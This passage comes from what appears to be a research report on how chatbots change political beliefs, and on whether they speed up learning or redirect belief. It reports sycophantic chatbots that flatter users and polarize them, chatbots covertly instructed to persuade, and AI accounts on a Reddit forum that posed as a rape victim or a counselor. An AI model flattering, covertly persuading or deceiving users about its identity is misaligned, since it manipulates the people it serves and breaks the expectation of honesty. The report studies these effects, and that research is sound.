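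Kroner Dale and colleagues warn developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark, because of the same gap between process and direction. In the 2019 poll, participants in Dallas turned against government-funded bonds for newborns. A developer who rewarded a model for reproducing that change might end up with a chatbot that argues against the bonds, which would be a directed persuader with positions taken from the poll. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a correlation near zero, and especially a negative correlation, as a reason to investigate, but they don't treat a correlation of 1 as the goal.

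They also plan to test new models on simulated users, and to recruit real people only when the simulation finds something unusual. This would make it affordable to test every new model. But a simulation that predicts people's reactions to today's chatbots could miss a new style of persuasion, which is the most important thing to detect.

A chatbot can also move opinion in a different direction from a deliberative poll because it informs people better. Suppose Dana's city holds a deliberative poll on the driving charge before announcing the discount for residents, and support falls. A month later, a chatbot that tells people about the discount might raise support. Judged against the poll, it would score badly for giving people a relevant fact that the poll's participants couldn't have known.

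Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend examining large divergences one at a time and being most suspicious of those that benefit the company behind the model. For example, deliberation made Americans less favorable to the proposal on using past conversations without informing users. If a company's chatbot made its users more favorable to it, an outside researcher would want to read the transcripts.

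### The same direction for different reasons

Even a close match could come from a model's political leanings. In an experiment described in *Large language models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot while looking for information became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preferences. If a model favors faster growth in solar power, and deliberation also tends to increase support for it, the chatbot will shift opinion in the same direction even if it never presents the other side.

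The most informative proposals are those where deliberation moves people away from the model's leanings. For example, if a left-leaning chatbot reduced support for the newborn bonds, as the weekend in Dallas did, its leanings could not explain why the two matched. If the chatbot matched the polls only where deliberation moved people left, its leanings would be the more likely explanation. Researchers could use the published data to check each proposal.

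### Why disagreement did not shrink

Average opinions moved in similar directions, but disagreement among participants did not shrink as it had in the polls. The table shows changes in the spread of opinion (standard deviation) and in the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, in points on the 0–10 scale.

| | Chatbot conversations | Deliberative polls |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion, US policy | +0.11 | −0.13 |
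| Spread of opinion, AI policy | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Distance between parties | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The difference in spread is uncertain because the increase after chatbot conversations was significant compared with participants' earlier answers, but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07).

The drop in the polls may not come entirely from deliberation either. Goyal and colleagues studied the 2023 forum in all four countries where it took place. On the typical question, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 9.3 percent among participants and by 5.8 percent among people who only answered the surveys. The typical difference between the groups on the same question was 1.7 percentage points, which would lower a standard deviation of 3 points by about 0.03 points. In the earlier forum on virtual worlds, the variance increased among participants on 28 of 71 questions.

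The distance between the political parties shrank significantly in the polls (p = 0.02) but did not change detectably after the chatbot conversations (p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but a rough calculation from the two p-values suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two results.

They suggest that *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might be responsible. In a deliberative poll, Dana would meet people who disagree with her, while a chatbot might agree with her and also with her brother-in-law, who thinks the opposite.

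Other research makes this plausible. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. Those were judgments of personal conduct, however, and a model that affirms someone's behavior too readily may still challenge their views on tax.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. However, these results don't show how sycophantic the six assistants in DeliberationBench were.

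Their results don't fit well with a strong effect of sycophancy. Such an effect should have pushed Democrats and Republicans further toward their own sides and widened the gap between the parties, but the gap grew by only 0.03 points, with a margin of error of very roughly 0.16. A weaker effect is still possible, since sycophancy might have canceled out some of the convergence that good information would have produced.

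The spread of opinion can also grow without any flattery. Suppose ratings start with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each conversation changes a person's rating by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.8, whatever their party or starting opinion. The new standard deviation is

√(3² + 0.8²) ≈ 3.10

which is an increase of 0.10, about what the researchers found, and the distance between the parties stays the same. Conversations could have this effect simply because people ask different questions. One person might ask about the cost of wind power and another about jobs, and each would come away with different reasons. In a deliberative poll, everyone gets the same briefing materials and hears the same experts.

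Another possibility is that parties converge when people meet their opponents, which doesn't happen in a conversation with a chatbot. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, agreement from a chatbot posing as a member of the other party made people warmer toward that party. The assistants in DeliberationBench had no party, so their agreement couldn't have this effect. But warmth toward a party is different from agreement on policy, so the experiment is only weak evidence for this explanation.

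One way to test for sycophancy is to compare the six models. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, a PsyPost article on research by Rathje and colleagues, reports that people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because the chatbots validated them. If validation also explains why participants in DeliberationBench enjoyed some models more than others, and if it pushes people's opinions apart, opinions should have diverged most among those who talked with the most enjoyed models. Researchers could get a stronger answer by randomly assigning some people to an assistant instructed not to flatter them and checking whether the parties then move closer together.

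### Is this evidence of accelerated learning?

Whether a chatbot moving opinion in the same direction as deliberation is evidence of accelerated learning depends on what "unaided" means. If it refers to what people would come to believe in ordinary life, a lasting move toward the deliberated opinion counts as redirected belief, because people mostly don't reach that opinion on their own.

If the unaided path is instead what people would think after careful reflection, the match is modest evidence of acceleration, because ten minutes with a chatbot might achieve part of what a weekend of deliberation does. But a chatbot can move opinion in the same direction as the poll and still move it too far. Suppose average support for the driving charge starts at 40 and deliberation would raise it to 65. A chatbot that raises it to 50 has taken people part of the way, while one that raises it to 95 has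 left them further from the deliberated opinion than they were at the start.

DeliberationBench also had no follow-up survey, so the changes may have faded within days. The benchmark uses the opinions that poll participants held at the end of deliberation, and those may not have lasted either. Nine of the 65 proposals come from the Dallas event, where about two thirds of the overall shift on divisive issues had disappeared ten months later. On those nine, a chatbot could match the benchmark perfectly and still cause a mostly temporary shift, as the Dallas weekend may have done.

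## How much belief change happens in everyday chatbot use?

DeliberationBench used ordinary assistants, but the researchers chose the topics and paid participants to take part. Dana might use a chatbot every day for recipes and work emails without mentioning the driving charge, so it would have little chance to change her mind about the charge. But paid experiments may also understate everyday influence, because they usually give people one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, while Dana may have come to trust hers over hundreds of conversations.

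An eight-week field experiment found that a chatbot with secret instructions to persuade its users barely changed their views. The experiment doesn't show how much ordinary chatbot use changes beliefs, because it had no non-users to compare with the chatbot users.

### How often people raise politics

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A paid experiment guarantees the first step. Suppose a conversation about the driving charge moves people's opinions by 10 points, but only 5 percent of the city's residents ever have one. Average opinion in the city then moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points.

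Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week. In the United States, about 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. By Election Day, the share of US conversations that touched on politics had risen to about 10 percent, and the share about elections or voting had risen to more than 5 percent, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

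These are shares of conversations, and the shares of people could be much larger. If users average 500 conversations a year and one conversation in 10,000 includes a request for voting advice, there would be an average of one request a year for every 20 users, so up to one user in 20 would ask for such advice.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9 percent of 4.30 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025. Users mostly wanted information, drafts or help with documents, and few stated an opinion. The users had agreed to release their conversations or had shared them publicly, so the conversations may not be typical.

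Even a practical request can give a chatbot influence, because someone who asks for a summary of a ballot measure sees only the facts the chatbot selects. Anthropic found that users asked for help choosing far more often in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. Voters often know little about these choices, and the largest gap in the experiments by Lin and colleagues was on a ballot measure. Everyday chatbot use may therefore influence votes most in contests that get little attention.

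When people choose their own questions, a chatbot may also affect what they do more than what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their uncertainty, explanations of inflation and understanding of economics stayed largely the same.

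### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import a file of preferences from the chatbot they normally used. They spent the first four weeks just getting used to the platform, and were paid for tasks such as planning a trip.

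The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fit naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, people in one of these two groups had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

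The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily in conversations about money. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. To create more openings, the researchers gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60 percent of the stealth group.

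| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for a basic income of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect plausibly lies between almost zero and 0.069 standard deviations. Weekly surveys detected no effect during the eight weeks and no clear sign of one building up.

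The stealth group was slightly more likely than people who used the unmodified chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it, by 0.113 standard deviations, or 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But they sent about as many messages as the others during the eight weeks and trusted the platform about as much. The researchers had paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave users who disliked the chatbot a reason to stay that they wouldn't have outside the study.

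### Low exposure explains only part of the result

It would be easy to conclude that hidden persuasion failed because people rarely encountered it. Velez and colleagues checked this by estimating the effect on people who actually had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, the average effect among them is roughly

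0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The researchers' unrounded figure is 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. If the hidden arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the effect across the whole group would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18. Low exposure cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the hidden arguments cut it by a further factor of about 2.7.

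Those arguments were brief. The sentences that named basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the arguments heard them more than twice as often as people whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The comparison also exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the stealth group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40 percent of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, after a month it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, which is four times the effect on the whole stealth group instead of ten times, and about twice the effect on those who heard the arguments.

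Another result suggests that the stealth effect also faded. Being in the stealth group had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among participants who had given the chatbot an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had given it one in the previous week. Temporary shifts would produce this pattern, but Velez and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis and warn against reading it as cause and effect, since people who had recently discussed money may differ from the rest.

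### A second experiment on social media

During the first four weeks, the researchers also paid 4,423 participants to talk about social media, to test how persuasive the platform could be when people had a reason to discuss the topic. Half used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest used one that gave a balanced account.

The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101, or 60 percent of the original effect. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for most of the following weeks. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

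A hidden instruction can therefore have a sizable effect if people spend time on the subject. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the first group drifted back or the second group caught up. Both groups had discussed social media with a chatbot, so the balanced conversations may have changed people's views too.

The longest-lasting change was in whether people agreed that scientists consider social media harmful. Eight weeks after the first survey, those who had talked with the one-sided chatbot were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree. The change may have lasted because a claim about what scientists think is easier to remember than a general impression, though with five questions and seven surveys, some differences will persist by chance.

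### What the comparison leaves out

The basic income experiment can measure the effect of adding a hidden instruction to a chatbot, but not the effect of the chatbot itself. Suppose average support for basic income would have stayed at 50 without any chatbot, eight weeks of ordinary use raises it to 55, and a hidden instruction in favor adds another point. The stealth group ends up at 56 and the comparison group at 55, so the measured effect is 1 point and excludes the 5 points from ordinary use.

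Those 5 points could reflect accelerated learning or redirected belief, or the chatbot might have had no effect. The researchers would have needed a comparison group without the chatbot to find out.

The experiment also can't show how long the hidden effect lasts. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the effect was so small. They note that a determined company could produce a larger effect than their restrained instruction did, for example by training the model to persuade. But they picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect even smaller effects on more polarized ones.

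### Is persuasion missing from the real world?

Several writers have argued that experiments overstate AI persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of it in the 2026 midterms and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that and lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7 percent of them, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texts 100,000 people would get 170 to 340 long exchanges.

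The reply rates are good evidence that campaigns struggle to get people's attention. The election result is much weaker evidence, because an AI-generated ad is not a conversation and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. An effect of one percentage point could easily have gone unnoticed in an election where the polls were off by four.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. None of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Because the campaigns failed to find an audience, these scores don't show whether they would have persuaded one.

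In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and that getting someone's attention is harder. Simon points out that this limits good uses as well as bad ones. A chatbot that can talk people out of conspiracy theories, for example, won't help believers who never open it.

AI persuasion can still be useful to a campaign despite its low reach. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that it costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

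Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers both kinds of evidence and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. Linch's best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Overall ability covers much more than changing a stated opinion in a chat, including building relationships and capturing attention, so this estimate doesn't contradict the finding that AI beats elite debaters at a narrower task.

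Linch also describes an exception, in which researchers secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. People post their opinions there to invite counterarguments, so the AI didn't need to win their attention. It also lied about who it was, sometimes posing as a rape victim or a trauma counselor, so its success can't be credited to its arguments alone.

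When Dana asks her own chatbot about the driving charge, she has already given it her attention. That makes her situation closer to the forum than to a campaign text message. We can therefore infer little from weak campaign effects about how much a default assistant influences people who come to it with questions.

Communication scholars Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most trials treat persuasion as a quick reaction to a message. They see it as a process that unfolds over time, can change people's behavior and where they look for information, and depends on what people think a chatbot is. In transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much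 darker."

Their criticism applies more to studies that end on the first day than to the conspiracy experiments, which followed people for two months. Random assignment is still the best way to find out whether a slow process has changed anyone's beliefs. But Wardle and colleagues are right that a survey about one opinion can miss a change of habits. If a chatbot leads Dana to stop reading the local paper, that could affect what she believes about dozens of later issues, even if her view of the driving charge stays at 40.

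### Do trust and influence build up?

Repeated use seems to make people more comfortable with a chatbot. On the basic income platform, average trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the hidden persuasion began. The persuasion then had a larger effect on people who trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations) than on those who didn't (0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

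Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied repeated use more closely. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no personal information.

Over several days, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more inclined to follow its advice. Personalization mattered less than repetition. It made no detectable difference to how close people felt, and after the first session both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the advice than the group with the plain chatbot. The group with the questionnaire-based profile then partly caught up.

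Greater trust didn't clearly lead people to accept suggestions blindly. In a final test, people with personalized chatbots did not accept impossible suggestions more often than people with the plain one. Those whose chatbot had a memory may have accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often, but this result was exploratory.

The study also found that after five days, people who used the plain chatbot or the one with a memory were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had been at the start. If that carries over to politics, Dana might talk less with her neighbors about the driving charge and so lose some of the influences that make up her unaided path.

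Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of these changes might have come from answering the same questions every day. About 10 percent of participants dropped out, and if they were the people who liked the chatbot least, the rise in closeness would look larger than it was. The study also measured attitudes to advice, not political beliefs, so it doesn't show whether a trusted chatbot would change Dana's view of the driving charge more than a new chatbot would.

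### Can an agreeable chatbot slow learning?

A chatbot can also hinder learning by confirming what people already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this can happen even to someone who reasons correctly from the evidence. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's view, but the user treats them as a fair sample.

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the charge will hurt local shops. She mentions this to a chatbot, which tells her about three cities where shops suffered. If she assumes that each example is twice as likely to turn up if such charges hurt shops than if they don't, her odds double three times, from 1:1 to 8:1, and she becomes 89 percent sure. But the chatbot would have found three such examples either way, so they should not have changed her estimate.

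If the charge is harmless to shops, Dana is now further from the truth than when she started. Three equally strong pieces of good news in the local paper would only bring her back to 50 percent, while the same news would bring her neighbor, who also started at 50 percent but never asked a chatbot, down to 11 percent. Dana may still reach the correct belief if she keeps reading, in which case the chatbot has delayed her learning. If she stops because she already feels sure, it has redirected her belief.

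It may help users to know that a chatbot might be flattering them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who know this and try to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is. When it is very sycophantic, they quickly notice and become skeptical. Real people may be slower to do so, especially if they enjoy the agreement.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agreeable chatbots correct fewer mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot and took a quiz before and after. Those who used the less sycophantic one changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. Because both groups used a chatbot, the comparison can't show whether the more sycophantic one left people worse off than working alone or just taught them less than the other chatbot did.

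## How could one experiment tell the two apart?

Researchers have compared chatbots with search engines, followed people for months and set opposing chatbots against each other, but mostly in separate studies. The design below is this report's proposal for combining these methods, and nobody has run it.

Each participant answers questions about one topic, such as the driving charge, over six months. They take a first survey, do one randomly assigned activity, and answer the same questions immediately afterwards. Three months later they answer again, receive the same balanced material as everyone else, and answer once more. They take a final survey three months after that.

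### Six groups

| Activity | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Talk with a default assistant | Chatbots change beliefs only when someone tells them to persuade |
| Chat about something unrelated | Beliefs would have changed just as much in ordinary life |
| Search the internet | Any research on the topic would have had the same effect |
| Talk with a chatbot arguing for a position | People end up in the same place whichever side they hear |
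| Talk with a chatbot arguing against it | The same explanation, tested from the other side |
| Take part in balanced deliberation | The assistant brought people to the view they would hold on reflection |

The main comparison is between the default assistant and the unrelated chat, which stands in for ordinary life. The other groups help explain the result. If the default assistant has a lasting effect compared with the unrelated chat but not compared with search, doing research changed people's beliefs, and the chatbot was just one way to do it. If the two opposed groups still differ once opinions have settled, the chatbots must have redirected at least one of them.

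Researchers should recruit only people who are willing to do any of the six activities, and assign them to activities afterwards. Otherwise the deliberation group would differ from the others because it would consist of people willing to spend a weekend discussing traffic.

The default assistant and the persuaders may have similar effects on some topics. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed the instruction to persuade from one version of their chatbot but still let it offer facts and counterarguments. That version lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, and they detected no difference between its effect and that of the version told to persuade. Most of the evidence on conspiracy theories counts against them, so a chatbot that just gives facts will sound much like one arguing against the theory. The default assistant and the persuaders are more likely to differ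 on the driving charge, which has good arguments on both sides.

Each participant should talk with only one kind of chatbot, because people learn how far to trust it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz, either alone or with a persuader. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. People working alone got 70 percent right. Those paired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82 percent right when it argued for the right answer and 55 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

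But Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. The share of people who followed it to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers did not clearly decline. People who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers were also less likely to follow it later. If Dana talked with a chatbot that argued for the driving charge and then with one that argued against it, her response to the second would partly reflect what she had learned about chatbots from the first.

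### Three kinds of question

The surveys should include facts with known answers, forecasts of events that will happen during the study, and policy questions.

Researchers can use factual questions to measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Policy questions, such as whether the city should charge drivers at all, can't be scored for accuracy, but a lasting redirection of belief is most likely to matter on those questions.

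Forecasts fall in between. Nobody knows the answer on the first day, so the chatbot cannot have memorized it in training. By the end of the study, everyone can look it up.

Results for one kind of question may not carry over to another. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) reports experiments in which people underreacted to new evidence when judging current conditions but overreacted to the same evidence when revising a forecast. A chatbot might therefore change Dana's forecast of next year's traffic more than her belief about current traffic, even if it gave her the same information about both.

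### What forecasts can show

Suppose the survey asks how likely the city's buses are to carry more passengers in June than in January. Both groups start at 40 percent. The default assistant tells people about new routes the city has already ordered, and their average forecast rises to 60 percent. The comparison group is still at 40 percent, but it hears about the routes over the next few months and reaches 60 percent in April. Since the conversations took place in January, the assistant has given its group a three-month head start. When the city publishes the June figures in July, researchers can also check whether the forecast was right.

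This depends on surveying the comparison group often enough to see when it reaches 60 percent. Researchers could ask a different random part of the group each month, so that nobody has to answer the same question six times.

One match could be a coincidence, so the test needs many forecasts. For each one, researchers calculate the chatbot's initial effect and how much the comparison group's forecast changes later. If the chatbot accelerates learning, the two numbers should be positively correlated, because the comparison group will later move in the same direction as the chatbot moved people on the first day. If it redirects beliefs or shifts them only temporarily, there is no reason to expect a correlation.

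Chance can create a correlation between the chatbot's first effect and the comparison group's later change, even if the chatbot teaches people nothing. The first effect is the AI group's average minus the comparison group's first average, and the later change is the comparison group's new average minus its first average. If that first average happens to be too low, both numbers will be too high. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the comparison group at random and using one half to measure the chatbot's effect and the other half to measure the later change.

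If the true correlation were 0.4, an experiment would need about 47 unrelated forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, or about 85 if the correlation were 0.3. Adding participants makes each forecast's average more precise but can't substitute for adding forecasts. Ten topics with six forecasts each would provide 60, though forecasts on the same topic wouldn't be fully unrelated.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to make six forecasts with the help of an AI assistant. Some had an assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and others had one instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events usually happen. Both groups were between 24 and 28 percent more accurate than a control group that had a weaker chatbot. Without one unusual question, which had hidden most of the difference between the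 two groups, the improvement was 41 percent with the good assistant and 29 percent with the overconfident one.

The wording of the forecasts matters too. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) points out that sensible forecasts of whether something will happen *by a certain date* often drift steadily in one direction. Suppose the council has a 10 percent chance each month of approving the charge. Its chance of doing so within six months is 47 percent. After three months without approval, only three months are left, and the chance has dropped to 27 percent.

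A forecast of 27 percent was wrong on the first day. If a chatbot had given people that number then, it would still have seemed to put them three months ahead, because the comparison group would reach the same number later. Questions about a quantity in a given month, such as the number of bus passengers in June, largely avoid this problem.

Forecasts are less useful for finding lasting redirection, because everyone who sees the city's June figures will then believe the same thing, whatever a chatbot told them in January. A chatbot can mislead people about the buses for those five months, but only the policy questions can show whether it changed what they want the city to do.

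### Giving everyone the same evidence

After the three-month survey, everyone reads the same short briefing and watches experts from both sides answer questions. If the groups then reach the same view, their earlier differences probably came from incomplete information. If a gap remains, the order of the arguments or the way a chatbot presented them probably mattered.

In the earlier example of ten facts about the driving charge, each worth 3 points, the group that heard only the six favorable facts averages 58, and the group that heard only the four unfavorable ones averages 28. Suppose both averages last for three months, and then everyone learns all ten facts. If people simply add the facts they were missing, the first group falls by 12 points, the second rises by 18, and both reach 46. But if people give only half as much weight to facts that contradict what they heard first, the groups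 end up at 52 and 37, still 15 points apart.

The order of evidence makes no difference to an ideal reasoner. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes classic research by Hogarth and Einhorn in which real people sometimes gave too much weight to the earliest evidence and sometimes to the latest.

*A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) reports both patterns in one experiment. The 547 participants took part in four weekly sessions about government health coverage. Some read articles in favor in the first week and articles against in the fourth, and others read them in the opposite order. What participants did in the second and third weeks also varied. The table shows average support on a scale from 1 to 7.

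| Weeks two and three | In favor first | Against first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read about other subjects | 5.43 → 4.47 | 3.75 → 5.35 | 1.68 → −0.88 |
| Chose their own articles | 5.56 → 5.19 | 3.74 → 3.95 | 1.82 → 1.24 |
| Read more articles on the first side | 5.63 → 5.40 | 3.50 → 3.82 | 2.13 → 1.58 |

People who read nothing relevant in between sided with whatever they had read last. But when people could choose from 35 articles, they mostly sided with the first argument they had read. Druckman and colleagues had predicted this because people tend to look for information that fits the opinion they already have. People who read one article on each side in the first week, and nothing relevant afterwards, stayed close to the control group, at about 4.9.

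Given these results, the briefing in the common-evidence stage should present both sides together, since one that supplied only the missing side might flip people's opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) offers some support for this. People judged claims about Covid-19 more accurately after two AI debaters argued opposite sides than after a single AI argued for a randomly chosen side.

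Researchers also shouldn't rely on the survey taken right after the briefing. The groups may all agree then only because they have just read the same thing. If the gap between them reopens by the final survey, the briefing had only hidden it temporarily.

Drug researchers use a similar method to find out whether a drug slows a disease or only eases its symptoms. In a *delayed-start trial*, one group takes the drug from the beginning, and the other takes a placebo first and the drug later. *A Novel Approach to Delayed-Start Analyses for Demonstrating Disease-Modifying Effects* (Liu-Seifert, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early example with the Alzheimer's drug tacrine. Patients who took a placebo for six weeks and then tacrine for six weeks ended with almost the same scores as patients who took tacrine for all twelve. Since the late starters had caught up, the drug had probably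 only eased symptoms.

A remaining gap is harder to interpret. According to *A review of clinical trial designs used to detect a disease-modifying effect*, early relief of symptoms might prevent the body from adapting to the disease in harmful ways, which would leave a lasting benefit even if the drug never affected the disease itself. Something similar could happen with beliefs. A short conversation might lead Dana to follow a group that campaigns for the charge, and three months of its posts might then keep her from taking the briefing seriously. Her belief would still have been redirected, but mostly by what she read after the conversation. Researchers could offer participants a page of headlines at the three-month survey, as Druckman and colleagues did, and record which articles they choose.

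A gap might also remain because people skimmed the briefing. A few questions about its contents would show who had taken it in.

### Predictions to write down in advance

Researchers should publish what each explanation predicts before they collect data, so that they can't choose an interpretation afterwards. The table lists these predictions for the default assistant and the unrelated chat, assuming a first effect of 10 points and a starting average of 40. The arrows show the change from the first day to the three-month survey.

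| Explanation | AI group | Comparison group | Gap after three months | Gap after the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated learning | 50 → 50 | 40 → 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary shift | 50 → 40 | 40 → 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected belief, due to missing facts | 50 → 50 | 40 → 40 | 10 | Close to 0 |
| Redirected belief, due to order or manner | 50 → 50 | 40 → 40 | 10 | Close to 10 |
| Mixture | 50 → 47 | 40 → 44 | 3 | Between 0 and 3 |

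The middle columns distinguish accelerated learning, where the control group catches up, from a temporary shift, where the effect fades. The last column helps explain a gap that remains after three months.

*What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease* sets out similar predictions for delayed-start trials. If a drug only slows the disease, the early starters should stay ahead, and both groups should decline at the same rate once everyone takes it. If it only eases symptoms, the two rates should differ for a while as the late starters catch up.

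One pattern in the table is ambiguous. If the comparison group is still at 40 after three months and the briefing closes the gap, researchers can't tell whether the group would have caught up later without it, because everyone has now been briefed. A larger study could delay the briefing until after the final survey for a random half of both groups. Everyone would still receive the same material, and researchers could see how beliefs changed over three more months among the people who waited.

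Researchers also need to decide in advance how much of the earlier gap must still be there to count as "remaining". Liu-Seifert and colleagues propose more than half. They explain that the problem in ADAGIO, a trial of the Parkinson's drug rasagiline, was using a fixed margin to compare how fast the two groups were declining. At the higher dose, the late starters overtook the early starters, but the trial still passed this test because both groups were declining so slowly that the margin was too wide to detect the difference.

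### How many people would it take?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40 percent of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. An initial effect of 10 points might therefore fall to 4 points after a month and perhaps 2 after three months, so the experiment should be able to detect a 2-point gap.

The number of people needed depends on how much their ratings vary. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each person's first rating has a correlation of 0.8 with their later one. Adjusting for the first rating reduces the standard deviation to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group then needs

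2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/2)² ≈ 880 people

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success.

If the gap closes, researchers need an equivalence test to show that the groups really are similar. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formula for the sample size. To show that two groups are within 2 points of each other, each needs

2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × (15/2)² ≈ 965 people

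This assumes that the true gap is exactly zero. If it is 1 point, each group needs about 2,800 people, because the result has to rule out a gap of 2 points, which is only 1 point from the true gap. Researchers shouldn't count an inconclusive test as evidence of accelerated learning.

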